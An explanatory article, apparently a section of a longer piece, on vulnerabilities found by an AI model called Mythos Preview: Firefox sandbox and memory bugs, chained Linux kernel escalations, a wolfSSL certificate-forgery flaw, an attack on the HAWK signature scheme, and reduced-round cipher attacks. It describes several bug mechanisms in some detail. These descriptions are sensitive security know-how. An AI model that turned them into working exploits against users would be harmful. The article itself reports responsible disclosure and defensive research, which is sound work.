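An exploitable bug is rarely enough to take over Firefox, because the browser sandboxes each website's code. That code runs in a process with few privileges, while a more powerful "parent" process handles files and the network.

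#### Twelve published examples

Mozilla normally keeps bug reports private for months after a fix, but it released twelve of these early. At least five concern escapes from a sandbox, which Anthropic's exploit tests had left out. To look for them, the model could rewrite any Firefox code that runs inside the sandbox, which an attacker who has taken over the sandboxed process can also do.

One of the twelve is a 20-year-old use-after-free in Firefox's handling of XSLT, a language for transforming documents. Firefox stores some of the data in a table, and when the table fills up, the browser moves it to a larger area of memory and releases the old one. Moving the table and using its entries are both normal operations. The bug appears only when a document triggers the move while another part of the program is still using an entry at the old address.

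Another bug, in Firefox, resembles the FFmpeg flaw with 65,536 slices. A cell in a web page's table can extend over several rows, and Firefox limits the number a page can specify. But a value of zero extends the cell to the end of the table section. A page that used zero and then added more than 65,535 rows overflowed a 16-bit counter. The test case is very short, yet fuzzers had missed the bug for years.

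A third bug, which involves no memory error, let a hijacked website process send the parent process a picture to use as desktop wallpaper, which the parent would then decode. This is dangerous only if the image decoder also has a flaw, so the bug is one possible step in an attack. To find it, the model had to detect that the parent was trusting data from a process an attacker might control, which crashes alone wouldn't have revealed.

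Mozilla called its choice of examples "somewhat arbitrary", but it was trying to show depth and variety, so they are probably more interesting than the average bug. According to SecurityWeek, Mozilla believes an elite human researcher could have found all 271 bugs, which suggests they were not fundamentally new in kind. Some were still hard to find, since they had remained in the browser for 15 or 20 years even though skilled people are paid to attack it.

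In JavaScript, many objects share a template called a prototype. Human researchers had several times escaped the sandbox by altering prototypes in the parent process, so Mozilla froze the prototypes. According to Mozilla's logs, the model tried this route many times and failed, which is good evidence that removing a whole class of flaws also works against AI systems.

### Why kernel CVE counts say little

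Unlike Mozilla, the Linux kernel team gives a separate CVE number to almost any bugfix that might matter for security. Under that rule, the three rollups in Firefox 150 would have become about 316 records, with no change in the danger to users.

Kernel developers have said that AI-assisted reports have improved, but also that most of the extra security reports from automated tools describe ordinary bugs. Both can be true, because a report can accurately describe a real mistake and include a good fix even if an attacker would gain nothing from the mistake.

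CVE-2026-31554 and CVE-2026-43074 are local privilege escalations, flaws that let someone who can already run code on a machine gain more control over it. Like Copy Fail, such flaws are most dangerous on servers that many customers share.

A rating for a single flaw can understate what it contributes to an attack. Mythos Preview combined two to four flaws each time it gained root access on Linux. Someone rating those flaws separately might reasonably have called some of them medium severity, although together they gave full control of the machine. Fixing a kernel bug that looks minor may therefore prevent an attack that nobody has yet put together.

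### Errors in cryptographic libraries

Most programs rely on a library such as OpenSSL or wolfSSL for cryptography, so one mistake in a library can affect many products. Mythos Preview found flaws in several major libraries, and Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) attributes them to errors in how programmers implemented the algorithms.

The wolfSSL flaw CVE-2026-5194 allowed certificate forgery. When you visit your bank's website, for example, the site presents a certificate, a digital document that links the bank's name to its cryptographic key. An organisation that your browser trusts has signed it. Your browser checks the signature, and if the check is sound, a criminal can't produce a certificate in the bank's name. A program that accepts a forged certificate will set up a properly encrypted connection to the wrong party.

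The flaw can make a program wrongly accept a certificate as valid without crashing, so an ordinary fuzzer could easily miss it, as with many of the flaws in curl.

These flaws can be severe, but they are mistakes in a library's code, and the algorithm it implements is sound. The library's programmers can correct the code, and users are safe once they install the new version. Libraries that perform the check properly were never at risk.

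### HAWK: a weakness in the design

In July 2026 Anthropic reported a flaw in the mathematics of a signature scheme called HAWK. A signature scheme lets someone sign a message with a private key so that anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it. HAWK's designers, including researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute CWI, intended it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most schemes in use today if anyone builds large enough ones. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK as experimental. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

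HAWK relies on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper, but in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, HAWK's public key describes a rotated copy of a simple grid, and the private key is the rotation. An attacker has to work out the rotation from the public key, a task called the Lattice Isomorphism Problem.

An automorphism of a lattice, or grid of points, is a movement that leaves it looking exactly the same, as when you turn a sheet of graph paper by 90 degrees. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a suitable automorphism of HAWK's lattice could use it to attack the scheme, but they hadn't shown whether this was feasible. Mythos Preview found one that nobody had exploited before and used it to speed up the search for the private key.

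The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy dismissed the crucial idea too early, and another showed how to make it work. A researcher trained in theoretical computer science, but not an expert in lattices, supervised them and gave occasional advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. The human contribution was small, though the published proof had shown what kind of object was worth looking for.

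#### How much weaker is HAWK?

Anthropic wrote that the attack effectively cut HAWK's key strength in half. Cryptographers measure strength as a power of two, so halving it cuts the work of an attack by far more than half. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the best attack was thought to need about 2⁶⁴ steps. The new one needs about 2³⁸, roughly 67 million times fewer.

The exponent for this version fell by about 40 per cent. "Half" refers to the size of the keys, because HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its old level of security. Small keys and fast signatures were part of the scheme's appeal, so doubling the key length removes much of the reason to choose it.

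The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's code should recover a HAWK-256 key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. At the same speed per step, the old attack would take around 28,000 years. The larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no users at risk. But it was very serious for HAWK's prospects, and PostQuantum.com reported in September that the designers had withdrawn the scheme the day after Anthropic published. CVSS scores don't capture this kind of severity, because they measure harm to systems in use.

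The result is also unusually easy to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages. You don't have to trust Anthropic, a contractor or the model's explanation.

### Why an attack on a design is new in a stronger sense

Most of the flaws that AI tools have found in code are new instances of familiar mistakes, but the attack on HAWK adds to cryptographic knowledge. It applies to every correct implementation of the scheme, so more careful programming could not have prevented it.

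A piece of code's review history also matters more than its age. NIST publishes candidate designs so that specialists will try to break them, and a design is short enough for one person to read in full. When a flaw survives two years of such review, it is much more likely that people looked and missed it.

Researchers have broken other candidates late in a NIST competition, and they have done worse damage than the HAWK attack without a model's help. They broke SIKE, an earlier candidate, completely in an hour on a laptop. The HAWK attack shows that a model can do work specialists would be pleased to publish, but it doesn't show that the work was beyond them.

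Anthropic's other cryptographic results concern weakened versions of algorithms that people do use. Ciphers such as AES, which protects much of the world's data, scramble a message by repeating the same operation several times. Researchers often attack a version with fewer repetitions, or "rounds", to see how much safety margin the full cipher has.

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Earlier attack | Mythos Preview's attack |
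|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | Far too slow to run | 200 to 800 times faster, still far too slow |
| LEA | 13 of 24 | About 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages | Under 2³⁰ messages, less than an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | Over 2⁷⁰ pairs of messages | Practical |

None of these attacks works on the full cipher. The one on AES requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, which will never happen in practice. The improvement came from removing a step in which the attacker had to try 256 possibilities. The replacement takes more calculation, but the model reduced the work elsewhere to make up for it.

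The AES result is also harder to trust than the HAWK one, because nobody can run an attack of that size and people have to check the reasoning instead. Mythos Preview found the attack in a week, and two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was right. Green notes that a computer-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem is the intended one. Cryptographers may therefore become as overloaded with results to check as maintainers are with bug reports, and far fewer people can check the cryptography.

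### The weaknesses announced in December

None of the July results affected a system in use. In early December 2026, governments and AI companies disclosed that models had led to other results that did affect systems in use, but they kept nearly all the details secret.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) made the first announcement, on 2 December. It urged the owners of the most sensitive US government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms that should resist quantum computers. One reason it gave was that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The next day Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026)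 reported that the centre had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels.

Two days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Each company had been testing models it had not yet released, and each had independently discovered that some cryptographic methods in use across the internet are weaker than people believed. The flaws are mathematical and "have always existed". They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public. But both companies brought forward their own move to those standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

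Many people confused this with a paper on lattices that Anthropic had published a few days earlier, but the two companies say the secret weaknesses are unrelated to it. The paper describes a theoretical weakness in two of the post-quantum algorithms, including ML-KEM. To exploit it, an attacker would need a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe", as Steven Bellovin put it in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026).

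#### Which algorithms?

Most secure connections that don't yet use post-quantum cryptography depend on elliptic curves, a family of algorithms whose most common versions use 256-bit numbers. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) argued that these versions are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Valsorda noticed that the NSA told organisations to look for systems that use them, but still accepted a larger curve, P-384, and the older RSA algorithm as stopgaps. Bellovin drew much the same conclusion, and added that the models had probably made no progress on factoring large numbers, the problem behind RSA.

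Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the new advisory would have listed the same choices whether or not anyone had found an attack. This is a strong objection because Valsorda's argument rests mainly on that list. Valsorda could still be right, but the advisory's wording is weak evidence.

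In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Cloudflare's Matthew Prince said that his company had been briefed and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. But according to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a widely used version of RSA. Prince may only have been advising caution, since RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography both need replacing anyway before large quantum computers arrive.

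#### How severe?

The public also doesn't know how strong the attacks are. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, observed that neither the companies nor the government had explained whether the findings weaken the mathematical assumptions or break them completely. An attack that cut the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰ would be a major discovery that nobody could use, but a government could carry out one that cut it to 2⁶⁰.

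US agencies wrote that the advances do not present an "immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda suggested that this could mean a barely practical attack, which a few rich organisations could afford now and more could afford later. That would fit both the reassurance and the urgency, but so would a purely theoretical result that the agencies expect someone to improve.

Whitehouse would not say whether the threat involves quantum computers, although Valsorda thinks it doesn't, because the advisory mentions no breakthrough in building them. The companies haven't revealed their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders can't tell whether both found the same weakness, which of them was first or how much the researchers contributed. With HAWK, anyone could run the code, but in this case the evidence consists of statements from two companies and two governments. That is enough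 to establish that something real exists, but not to rate its severity.

If the attacks turn out to be practical, they will be harder to deal with than any of the coding errors. Mozilla could fix 271 bugs in one release and send it to hundreds of millions of people. Replacing an algorithm means changing the software at both ends of a connection, along with the certificates and devices that depend on it, and it doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later. Bellovin notes that some government secrets must be kept for 75 years or more, but that few people will care about his Amazon purchases by then.
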